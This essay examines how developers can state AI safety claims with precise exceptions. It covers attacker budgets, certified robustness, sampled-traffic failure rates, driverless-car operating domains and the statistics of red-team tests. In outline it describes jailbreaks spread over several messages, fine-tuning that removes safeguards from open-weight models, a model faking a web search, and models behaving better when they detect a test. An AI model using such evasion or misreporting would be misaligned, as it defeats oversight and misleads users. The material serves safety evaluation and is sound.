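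Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that filtering was what made the models in *Deep Ignorance* resistant. Using little compute, they rearranged the numbers inside the filtered model without changing any of its answers. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, this version answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for an unfiltered model and 58.5% for the original filtered model. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it slower to learn than the filtered one. These results show that an attacker who knows the trick may need far fewer steps than the published number, but they come from three runs of one type of attack and don't show that filtering never helps.

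Before fine-tuning, the rearranged models gave the same answers as the originals to every prompt, yet they differed in how fast they learned. A developer therefore can't tell how well a model resists fine-tuning by testing it only with prompts.

### Why an access clause needs a budget

An access level describes what attackers can reach, but not how hard they try or how skilled they are. With the same prompt access, the Times's contractor could have made tens of thousands of attempts and a casual reader only one. Similarly, saying that it cost $80 to restore a protein model is far more informative than saying that someone with the weights could restore it.

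An attacker's skill matters at least as much when they have the weights as when they use prompts. Casper and colleagues found that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best defenses withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions that some leading methods for removing knowledge failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A developer who reports a number of steps should therefore say who ran the attack and how many variations they tried.

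Attackers may also be able to make up for limited access with a larger budget. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) studied this trade-off for auditors, who also try to learn about a model with limited means. The study trained small programs to carry out three auditing tasks, varying each program's size, its access to the model and the number of queries it could make. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries and larger programs helped more than deeper access, but for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answers for others, access was decisive. The trade-off may also vary for attackers, so a developer has to measure the effect of a budget separately at each access level.

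A safety claim that covers people who have the weights but doesn't limit their budget would probably be false for any model, since Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Excluding those people makes the claim easier to defend, but for an open-weight model that means excluding everyone who downloads it. A claim such as "attackers with the weights, $100 of computation and only public training data achieve at most 60% of the listed goals" avoids both problems. This claim may not be reassuring, but a company deciding whether to release the weights can compare it with what the same attackers could achieve without the model.

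## Stating the exception by the inputs covered

Limits on attempts and access describe attackers, but most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it. Developers who make a claim that covers ordinary users have to state which inputs it applies to. They can do this without mentioning failure by drawing a sharp boundary around particular inputs, describing a sample of real traffic, or naming a condition measurable while the system runs.

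### A ball around a photograph

A computer stores a picture x as a list of numbers. If someone alters the picture, δ is the list of changes to those numbers. The size of the change, written ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in δ. The ball of radius r around x contains every picture x + δ for which ‖δ‖ is less than r. Anyone who has both pictures can check whether the altered one lies in the ball, without knowing how a classifier labels it.

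Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, show how to turn any image classifier into one whose label provably stays the same inside such a ball. Slightly simplified, the method works like this:

1. Choose a noise level σ and add random noise of that strength to many copies of the picture. The noise follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
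2. Let the original classifier label the noisy copies. The new, "smoothed" classifier returns the label that the original one is most likely to give them.
3. Label another 100,000 noisy copies. From the results, calculate a number p such that, with 99.9% confidence, a noisy copy has at least probability p of getting that label.
4. If p is greater than 1/2, the certified radius is R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, issue no certificate.

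Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so a noise level of σ = 0.5 gives R ≈ 1.16. A change of size 1 could alter a single pixel value by its full range of 255, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 each.

The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the picture by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ, which lowers the original label's probability most if the copies with other labels all lie in that direction. Even then, the original label keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.5 reduces the guaranteed probability from 99% to about 91%. A change of size 1.16 reduces it to 50%, beyond which another label could become more likely.

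Inside the radius, the smoothed classifier's label won't change, whatever method the attacker uses. The only doubt is the 0.1% chance that the sampling in step 3 overestimated p. But the label isn't guaranteed to be correct, since a dog classified as a truck can also have a certificate. Cohen and colleagues therefore also report how many of 500 ImageNet test pictures got both the correct label and a certificate of a given radius.

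| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The certificate does not establish whether a change larger than the radius would alter the smoothed label. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any such change, some classifier with the same p would have a different smoothed label. The developer's classifier may or may not be one of these.

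The claim isn't circular, even though the radius R depends on how the classifier labels noisy copies of the picture, because the developer calculates R before anyone alters the picture. A failure inside the ball would still count against the claim. But "stable within the certified radius" is a weak guarantee if most radii are tiny. It is more informative to give a fixed radius and the share of pictures that reach it, such as 37% at 1.0.

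### Certificates for prompts

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that language models work with a fixed vocabulary, so the theory of normally distributed noise, which involves adding random numbers to the input, doesn't carry over directly. Researchers can change characters at random instead. SmoothLLM, a defense Robey presents, does this to several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calls SmoothLLM the first formal certificate against jailbreaks.

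The certificate assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once k or more of its characters change. Cohen and colleagues needed no such assumption about the attacker or the classifier. The assumption also brings back the old problem, because if an attack gets past the defense, the developer can say that it evidently wasn't k-unstable, so the guarantee never covered it. To check this independently, someone has to change k characters of the attack and try the altered versions on the undefended model.

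More recent work relaxes the assumption. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* allows an attack to survive the changes with a small probability ε and derives the resulting bounds from data. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defenses in general and presents a new defense that also holds up against attacks that adapt to it.

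These guarantees suit attacks that rely on a fragile string of characters. A role-play prompt in plain English will usually still work with a few typos, and so will the request "skip the warnings". *Towards Realistic Guarantees* also treats attacks spread over several conversation turns as a separate threat, which can raise attack success by up to 32 percentage points. A chatbot developer can therefore use a certificate for one kind of attack, but needs another way to describe what ordinary users type.

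### A failure rate on described traffic

The most direct way is to take a sample of what users really sent and report how often the model fails on it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for several versions of GPT-5:

1. They took a random sample of user messages from conversations with an earlier model, keeping everything that came before each message and removing everything after it.
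2. They had the new model write the next answer.
3. Automated graders with fixed instructions counted the answers that showed each kind of unwanted behavior.
4. After the new model's release, the same graders examined its real conversations, to see whether the forecast had been right.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Whether a conversation belongs to the sample doesn't depend on the new model's answer, so the criterion is independent.

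The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, rather than to a change in what users asked. A claim about traffic should therefore also state which tools and settings the model had.

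Sampled traffic has another advantage over purpose-written tests. A model is less likely to take it for a test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests, it labeled 5.4% of the real ones, 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests.

### What the description has to include

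A reader can't interpret a rate "on real conversations" without knowing whose conversations they were. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, OpenAI employees, Enterprise customers, the API, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. They acknowledge that their rates best represent the conversations that remained.

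The dates of the inputs matter too. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

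The languages belong in the description because an average can hide a small group with a high failure rate. In this hypothetical sample, the developer claims that at most 0.05% of conversations contain a harmful answer:

| Language | Conversations | With a harmful answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90,000 | 18 | 0.02% |
| Spanish | 9,000 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Welsh | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| All | 100,000 | 40 | 0.04% |

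The claim is true, but one in 50 Welsh conversations goes wrong, about 100 times the rate for English. If the developer filters out languages its graders can't read, including Welsh, the overall rate falls to 0.02% without any change to the model. That filter is an exception, and the developer has to state it even if the reason was purely technical.

The small group may also be the one a safety claim is mainly for. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. If ChatGPT failed all of them and nobody else, it would still be safe for 99.85% of its users. A developer should therefore report separate rates for groups at particular risk, and sample enough of their conversations to make those rates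 reliable.

OpenAI doesn't expect this method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers still need people to search deliberately for failures this rare.

### Where a driverless car may drive

Makers of driverless cars state their exceptions through an operational design domain, which California's regulations define as the conditions in which the self-driving system "is designed to properly operate". These conditions include geographic area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. If the domain were defined as the conditions in which the system does operate properly, every crash would count as outside it.

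Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) contains a good example of a short exception. The company's robotaxis may drive on all types of road in the mapped area, including freeways, at all speed limits and hours, and in all rain and fog. They may not drive without a human when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. "Widespread" is vague, but a person at the roadside can usually tell whether it applies without knowing how the car behaved. Waymo has designed the cars to enter a state of minimal risk if they meet conditions outside their limits.

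According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a manufacturer such as Waymo names the domain in its application, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve it. The manufacturer also needs approval before it expands the area. But Waymo may tighten the limits for some or all of its cars at any time, so anyone investigating a crash has to know which limits applied when it happened.

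In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways starting November 11, until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections.

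These incidents counted as failures because freeways were part of the approved domain and nobody attributed the incidents to snow. They should count even if someone argues that Waymo doesn't offer rides on a closed stretch of road, because the cars drove into the closure themselves, and a failure shouldn't be exempt from a claim just because the system left its domain.

The DMV then removed all freeways from the domain, although the clearest trouble was with construction zones. This makes sense because the car itself has to apply the exception. It can use a map to identify a freeway before entering it. To avoid construction closures, it would have to recognize them, and a car that could do this reliably would presumably not have driven into one. An operating condition is useful only if someone can measure it even when the system is making a mistake.

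The change applies to future driving and doesn't excuse the cars that entered the closure. Waymo also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

### The length of a conversation

The length of a chatbot conversation is even easier to measure than snow, because software can count the messages. In February 2023, Microsoft found that very long sessions could confuse the model behind its new Bing chatbot. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Comeau (2023), *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*, reports that the company raised the limits to 6 and 60 a few days later.

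The limit was more than an exception, because Microsoft ended the session and nobody could use the chatbot outside the stated condition. Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But the five-turn limit allowed only ten messages, so this figure doesn't show how many conversations the limit cut short.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) makes a similar admission without specifying a limit. The company published it on August 26 in response to cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It acknowledged that its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones, as THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports. This was useful to know, and OpenAI could have kept quiet to protect its record. But as an exception to a safety claim, "long" would need a number, because without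 one a developer could call any conversation long once it had gone wrong.

The later figures have the same gap. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that an updated model was over 95% reliable in long, challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A model that already responds safely 95% of the time can't do so 50% more often, so the two announcements must use different tests or ways of counting. The May announcement doesn't specify how many messages make a conversation long. Its results come from tests that OpenAI built to be difficult, so they are not failure rates for ordinary traffic.

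A developer who sets a message limit should apply it to the answer's position in the conversation, not to the conversation's final length. If a claim covers "conversations of up to 20 messages", and the chatbot gives a harmful answer in message 8, the claim stops covering that answer if the user argues with it until the conversation reaches 30 messages. Changing the wording to "answers within the first 20 messages" avoids this, and lets anyone determine before the chatbot answers whether the claim will cover the answer.

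Length also matters for AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behavior that the existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Tests of single steps therefore cannot replace tests of long runs.

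OpenAI wrote new tests based on these failures, added a monitor that reviews the whole run, and restored limited access. It concluded that evaluations should match the length of runs in real use. A developer who has tested only runs of up to an hour could state that limit in the claim and have the software stop the agent after an hour.

### Who can check, and how much is left out

| How the claim marks out its inputs | Who can check whether a case is covered | When | How much of actual use it covers |
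|---|---|---|---|
| A ball around an input | Anyone who has the original and the altered version | As soon as the altered version exists | Usually unknown, and very little for chatbots |
| A sample of traffic | Mostly the developer, because conversations are private | Once the developer has described the sample | Potentially most ordinary use, minus whatever the filters remove |
| An operating condition | The operator, and often users and regulators | While the system runs | Whatever share of use the logs show |

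The sample is the hardest part for outsiders to check. Users can tell whether their own conversation had an attachment, but they can't see whether the developer sampled the rest fairly. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally can't access real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat is a partial substitute. Using it, they correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would do better on a given kind of misbehavior, compared with 50% for guessing.

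A developer can also combine a traffic sample with an operating condition, for instance by reporting a failure rate for answers within the first 20 messages in March's traffic.

A precise exception can still be a bad one, and precision may make it easier to leave out the cases people care about. Many tidy boundaries would exclude long conversations with distressed users, like those in the Raine case, while "safe except under attack" at least sounds as if it covers them. The remedy is to report the excluded share of use beside the claim, so that buyers can see how much the claim doesn't cover.

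The share of inputs a claim leaves out depends on the unit counted. Suppose 94% of a chatbot's conversations have six messages and the other 6% have 60. A claim about the first 20 messages of each conversation leaves out part of only 6% of conversations, but it leaves out 26% of messages (240 of the 924 in every 100 conversations). The developer should report both percentages. Similarly, Waymo's count of five areas out of 13 doesn't measure the share of its driving on freeways, which would require a count of miles.

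Even a small excluded share can contain the most serious cases. The developer can therefore also report how many of the excluded conversations its own filters flagged for self-harm, and how often the chatbot failed in them. It can publish these figures without promising anything about those conversations. A developer that can't read conversations for privacy reasons can often still count them.

Reporting the excluded share also makes it harder for a developer to narrow a claim without readers noticing. In this example, if the developer responds to failures between the sixth and the twentieth message by promising safety only for the first five, the excluded share rises from 26% of messages to 46%.

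## What a failure or a clean test does to the restated claim

A developer who has settled the attacker's budget, the attacker's access and the inputs covered can combine them in one claim. For a hypothetical chatbot, "safe except under adversarial attack" might become:

*From March 1 to August 31, an attacker who can only send prompts, and who makes up to 100 attempts at each request on list L, gets a harmful answer from version 3 of the chatbot to fewer than 1% of the requests.*

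| Part of the claim | What it means here |
|---|---|
| Success criteria | The answer gives dangerous help that the prompt didn't already contain |
| Covered inputs | 5,000 harmful requests on list L, all with equal weight |
| Access | Prompts only |
| Budget | 100 attempts per request, using any technique |
| Tolerated failure rate | Fewer than 1% of requests |
| Version and date | Version 3, from March 1 to August 31 |

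The first four rows make up the threat model that Chouldechova and colleagues ask for. The restated claim no longer depends on the words "attack" and "misuse", so nobody can protect it after a failure by broadening what they mean.

### What a clean test proves

In March, testers draw 299 requests at random from list L, use the full budget of attempts on each, and never get a harmful answer. One trial is one request with all its attempts, so this test has 299 trials, not 29,900.

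Let p be the share of requests on which such an attacker would succeed. If the trials are independent, the chance of no success in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The argument from the clean test then goes like this:

1. The claim is false only if p is at least 1%.
2. If p is exactly 1%, the chance of a clean test is 0.99^299, or about 4.95%. If p is higher, the chance is lower.
3. So if the claim is false, the testers had less than a 5% chance of seeing what they saw.

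The number is 299 because with 298 trials the chance would be just over 5%. More generally, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

This doesn't make the claim 95% likely to be true, because that probability also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test. If p were 0.5%, the claim would be true and the chance of a clean test would be about 22%. A clean test is therefore about 4.5 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. Someone who had ruled out all other rates and thought these two equally likely should now be about 82% confident in the lower one.

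The calculation also assumes that the judge notices every success. If the judge misses a quarter of them, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.75%, and the chance of an apparently clean test rises to over 10%. The testers would then need 398 trials instead of 299.

### Why clean tests say little about rare harms

A 1% failure rate would be far too high for some harms, such as practical help with a biological weapon. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Bandana Kaur calculates how rare a harm can be before a clean test stops being informative. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a company that sells API security.

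Kaur compares two possibilities, that the failure rate is p and that it is half of p, and requires a clean test to at least halve the odds of the higher rate. Slightly simplified, the derivation is:

1. A clean test of n independent trials multiplies those odds by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.
2. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np/2).
3. For the result to be 1/2 or less, np must be at least 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.
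4. If 100,000 trials is the most anyone can afford, p must be at least 0.0000139, or about 1 in 72,000.

For harms rarer than that, Kaur concludes that no benchmark of feasible size can provide the required evidence. The algebra is correct, but the boundary depends on the halved rate, the halved odds and the ceiling of 100,000 trials. A laboratory that could run a million independent trials would lower the boundary to about 1 in 720,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is rarer than the boundary, since nobody has good measurements of how often the worst harms occur.

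Halving the odds is a modest demand, but stricter ones soon become impractical. To support a claim of "fewer than 1 in 100,000" as strongly as the March test supported "fewer than 1%", the testers would need 299,572 requests, or about 30 million attempts at 100 per request.

When catastrophic answers are too rare for a test to detect, a developer can count something more common. Kaur points out that a stricter judge, one that also flags borderline answers, raises the measured rate and can make it high enough to detect. But the result is then about borderline answers, and the developer needs a further argument to connect them to the catastrophic ones.

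### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

A clean test is informative only if an unsafe system would probably have done worse. The table shows how much more likely an attack is to fail on a safe system than on an unsafe one, for different attack success rates. The first row describes a single request at the two rates compared above, and the others use Kaur's illustrative numbers, which don't come from any real test.

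| Chance of success on an unsafe system | Chance of success on a safe system | How many times as likely a failed attack is on the safe system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 |

One failed attack of the kind in the second row is stronger evidence than the whole March test, which gave a combined factor of about 4.5 (1.005^300). So Kaur's result for rare harms is an argument against tests that hardly discriminate, and skilled attackers may still provide useful evidence.

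The last row shows why a high success rate elsewhere doesn't make an attack a good test. If the attack breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often, its failure on this system isn't evidence that the system is safe. Refusing an old list of jailbreak prompts isn't evidence of safety either if every current model refuses them.

Testers can find the first number in a row by trying the attack on a model they know is unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. The second number is harder to get because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe enough. Both numbers can mislead if the chatbot detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

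### Why adaptive attacks strain the calculation

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that the trials are independent. This is already doubtful for fixed lists of prompts, because their writers often produce many variations on a few templates. If n prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, they are equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent prompts. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 299 requests would be equivalent to only about 157 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 1.9%.

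Adaptive attackers make this worse because they use each answer to choose the next prompt. Kaur therefore counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. The March test partly allows for this by counting 100 attempts at one request as a single trial. But if the testers discover a trick on one request, they will use it on the next, so the requests aren't independent either.

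Suppose one expert team in ten would find a trick that works on every request, and the other nine would find nothing. The average success rate is 10%, ten times the claimed limit. Yet one randomly chosen team has a 90% chance of finding nothing, whether it attacks 299 requests or all 5,000. To bring the chance of a clean test below 5%, the developer would need 29 teams that don't share their discoveries. Developers rarely hire that many, and a clean test by a single team is mostly evidence about that team's abilities.

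### A failure outside the limits

In April, a user gets a harmful answer on the 140th attempt by spreading a forbidden request over several messages. The claim covers only the first 100 attempts, so it still stands. This limit isn't a circular exception, because the log would show 140 attempts even if the last one had failed.

The failure still matters to people deciding what to do about the chatbot. In the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, the reported narrow jailbreak didn't refute Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks. But that claim didn't settle whether the model was too dangerous to leave available, which the US government was deciding. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* made a more relevant argument, that other public models could find the same software flaws.

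A failure outside the limits can also soon lead to one inside them. If the April user posts the method online, the next person may need only one attempt.

### A failure inside the limits

In June, the developer repeats the test with 299 new requests, and the testers know the posted method. They succeed on 12.

A single success would not have refuted the claim, which allows a failure rate of almost 1%. At exactly 1%, testers should expect about three successes in 299, and they have about a 3% chance of seven or more. One success in a large test can even support the claim. Kaur compares rates of 1% and 0.5% in a test of 520 prompts. A single harmful answer favors the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. But if the rate is 1% or less, the chance of 12 or more successes in 299 is below 1 in 10,000, so the claim is false.

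The developer now has to decide how to revise it, which mathematicians also have to do when someone finds a counterexample to a theorem. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The pupils believe that

V − E + F = 2,

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a pupil called Alpha describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

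Another pupil, Delta, calls the hollow cube a "monster" and offers a new definition of "polyhedron" that excludes it. More definitions follow as new counterexamples appear. Alpha sarcastically suggests that Delta just define a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the exception circular. Real mathematicians have come close to doing this. Lakatos quotes Schläfli, who in 1852 denied that a certain star-shaped solid was a genuine polyhedron because it didn't satisfy the formula.

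The chatbot's developer could do the same by announcing that people who spread a request over several messages are "manipulating the session" rather than "sending prompts", and therefore have more than the permitted access. Nothing in the March claim supports this, and ordinary users often send several messages.

**Listing exceptions one by one.** In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a pupil called Beta accepts that the counterexamples are real and restricts the theorem to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When the teacher mentions two pyramids joined along an edge, Beta adds "multiple structure" to the list. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) notes that Beta's method differs from Delta's because Delta denies that there are any counterexamples. Beta is more honest, but has no reason to think the list is complete. The list is incomplete, because a small cube sitting in the middle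 of a larger cube's top face has none of the listed features and gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 instead of 2.

A developer would be following Beta if it excluded requests spread over three messages, then requests spread over four, then requests split between a message and an attached file. Anyone can apply these exceptions without seeing the answer, but adding them is no reason to expect the next test to go better. Fixing a system against one technique at a time has a similar weakness. Anthropic aimed its new classifier for Fable 5 at the one method Amazon researchers had reported. The company's promise still covered that method, but success against one method is weak evidence of success against the next.

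**Finding the faulty assumption.** Lakatos's teacher prefers to ask where the proof went wrong. The first step of the proof is to imagine that the polyhedron is made of thin rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. A solid shaped like a picture frame can't be flattened this way because of the hole through it, and its sum is 0. So the first step doesn't work for every polyhedron, as the proof had assumed it would. The teacher declares the original theorem false and states a new one, which covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat after losing a face. One can check this condition without counting corners, edges or faces, and it comes from the reasoning behind the original theorem.

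Even a good revision can turn out to be false. The small cube on the larger one refutes the new theorem too. It meets the condition, but one of its faces is ring-shaped, and the proof had also assumed that a cut from corner to corner always divides a face in two. The teacher makes that assumption a condition as well.

The chatbot's developer looks for the assumption that made the chatbot seem safe. The chatbot relies on a filter that reads one message at a time, so the developer had assumed that every harmful request appears whole in a single message. Adding this assumption as a condition would exclude many real conversations from the claim, so the developer instead changes the filter to read the whole conversation, up to 8,000 words. The new claim covers only answers given within that limit, which software can check by counting the words before the chatbot answers.

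Developers can use this method only if they have an argument to examine, and often they don't. If nobody knows why a model refuses dangerous requests, nobody can tell which assumption failed. The developer can then only choose a narrower limit and find out whether it holds.

### A rule for honest revision

Whichever method the developer uses, an honest revision has three requirements:

1. The developer records the old claim as false, together with the failures that refuted it.
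2. The new limit rests on an independent criterion.
3. The developer tests the new claim on fresh cases.

In the example, the public record shows that the claim about version 3 was false in June, when testers succeeded on 12 of 299 requests. Version 4 has the new filter and a new claim, and in July testers attack it with 299 requests that nobody has used before. The 12 old failures are useful for checking the repair, but they can't support the new claim because the developer designed the filter with them in mind.

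Without the first requirement, the developer could keep adding exceptions like Lange's runner and appear never to have been wrong. The third requirement also makes the developer publish every test. A system with a 1% failure rate will pass about one test in 20 by luck, so a developer who repeats the test 14 times has about an even chance of getting at least one clean result to advertise. Kaur recommends that developers register the harms, the sampling method and the decision criteria in advance.

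Anthropic partly followed this rule after the June dispute. It described the reported bypass as a borderline case, in which Fable 5 had done routine defensive work that its classifiers block only as a precaution. In July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers are and aren't meant to block, along with a draft scale for jailbreak severity, both of which others can apply to later cases.

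The July list and the draft severity scale don't entirely settle the earlier case. In one instance, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and the July list includes exploit development among the things Anthropic expects to block. On the severity scale, the same code would probably score zero, since every other model Anthropic tested could write it too. These judgments are compatible if the developer counts the failure and separately reports how much harm it could do. The draft scale guards well against excuses, because reviewers may raise the calculated score but not lower it. It also shows why a claim needs a date. A jailbreak that found the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect it, but scores zero today.

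### Methods that nobody listed

The restated claim limits attackers to prompts and to 100 attempts per request, and it covers any method they use within those limits. Its conditions can therefore be complete even if attackers invent methods that the developer didn't foresee. The 12 successes from spreading a request over several messages count against the claim whether or not anyone foresaw that trick.

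The objection is stronger against the evidence than against the claim. The claim covers all methods, while the March test tried only those that the testers knew or could invent. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), arguments that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe must assume that the testers are about as good as the users, and the system itself, at finding dangerous strategies. Nobody can guarantee this six months ahead, but the developer can pay for better testers, repeat the test when new methods appear, and withdraw the claim when one of those methods works.

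### Limits that only an auditor knows

Another objection is that precise claims help attackers. A developer who publishes a limit of 8,000 words shows attackers that they should try longer conversations, and one who publishes list L shows them which requests the defenders studied. The claim "safe except under attack" reveals neither.

The developer could instead give the full claim to an outside auditor before testing and publish only the result. This would prevent the developer from changing the exception after a failure, provided the auditor keeps the original claim and can say publicly when a failure falls within it. Keeping list L secret also improves the test, because the developer can't train the chatbot on the listed requests. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold such lists under controlled access.

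But if the limits are secret, users can't tell whether the claim covers them. A hospital needs to know whether its long conversations with patients fall within the 8,000-word limit. An auditor's assurance that some limit exists won't help, and a verdict alone wouldn't either. Anthropic reported that government researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is some evidence, but a customer can't learn from it what budget the testers had or how often they succeeded.

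Secrecy also makes it easier for a developer to promise too little. Beta eventually restricts the claim to polyhedra without dents or holes, and the teacher objects that this may leave out many others for which the formula holds. A developer could likewise pass every test by limiting its safety claim to short, simple conversations, and if the limits were secret, only the auditor would notice.

The best compromise is to keep the requests on list L and the details of successful attacks confidential and to publish the rest: the access level, the budget, the tolerated failure rate, the dates, the word limit and the share of real use that falls outside it. Attackers learn something from the word limit, but they could discover it by trying longer conversations, while most users have no practical way to discover it. If a limit is so easy to exploit that publishing it would be dangerous, the developer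 should fix the weakness or have the software end the conversation at that limit.
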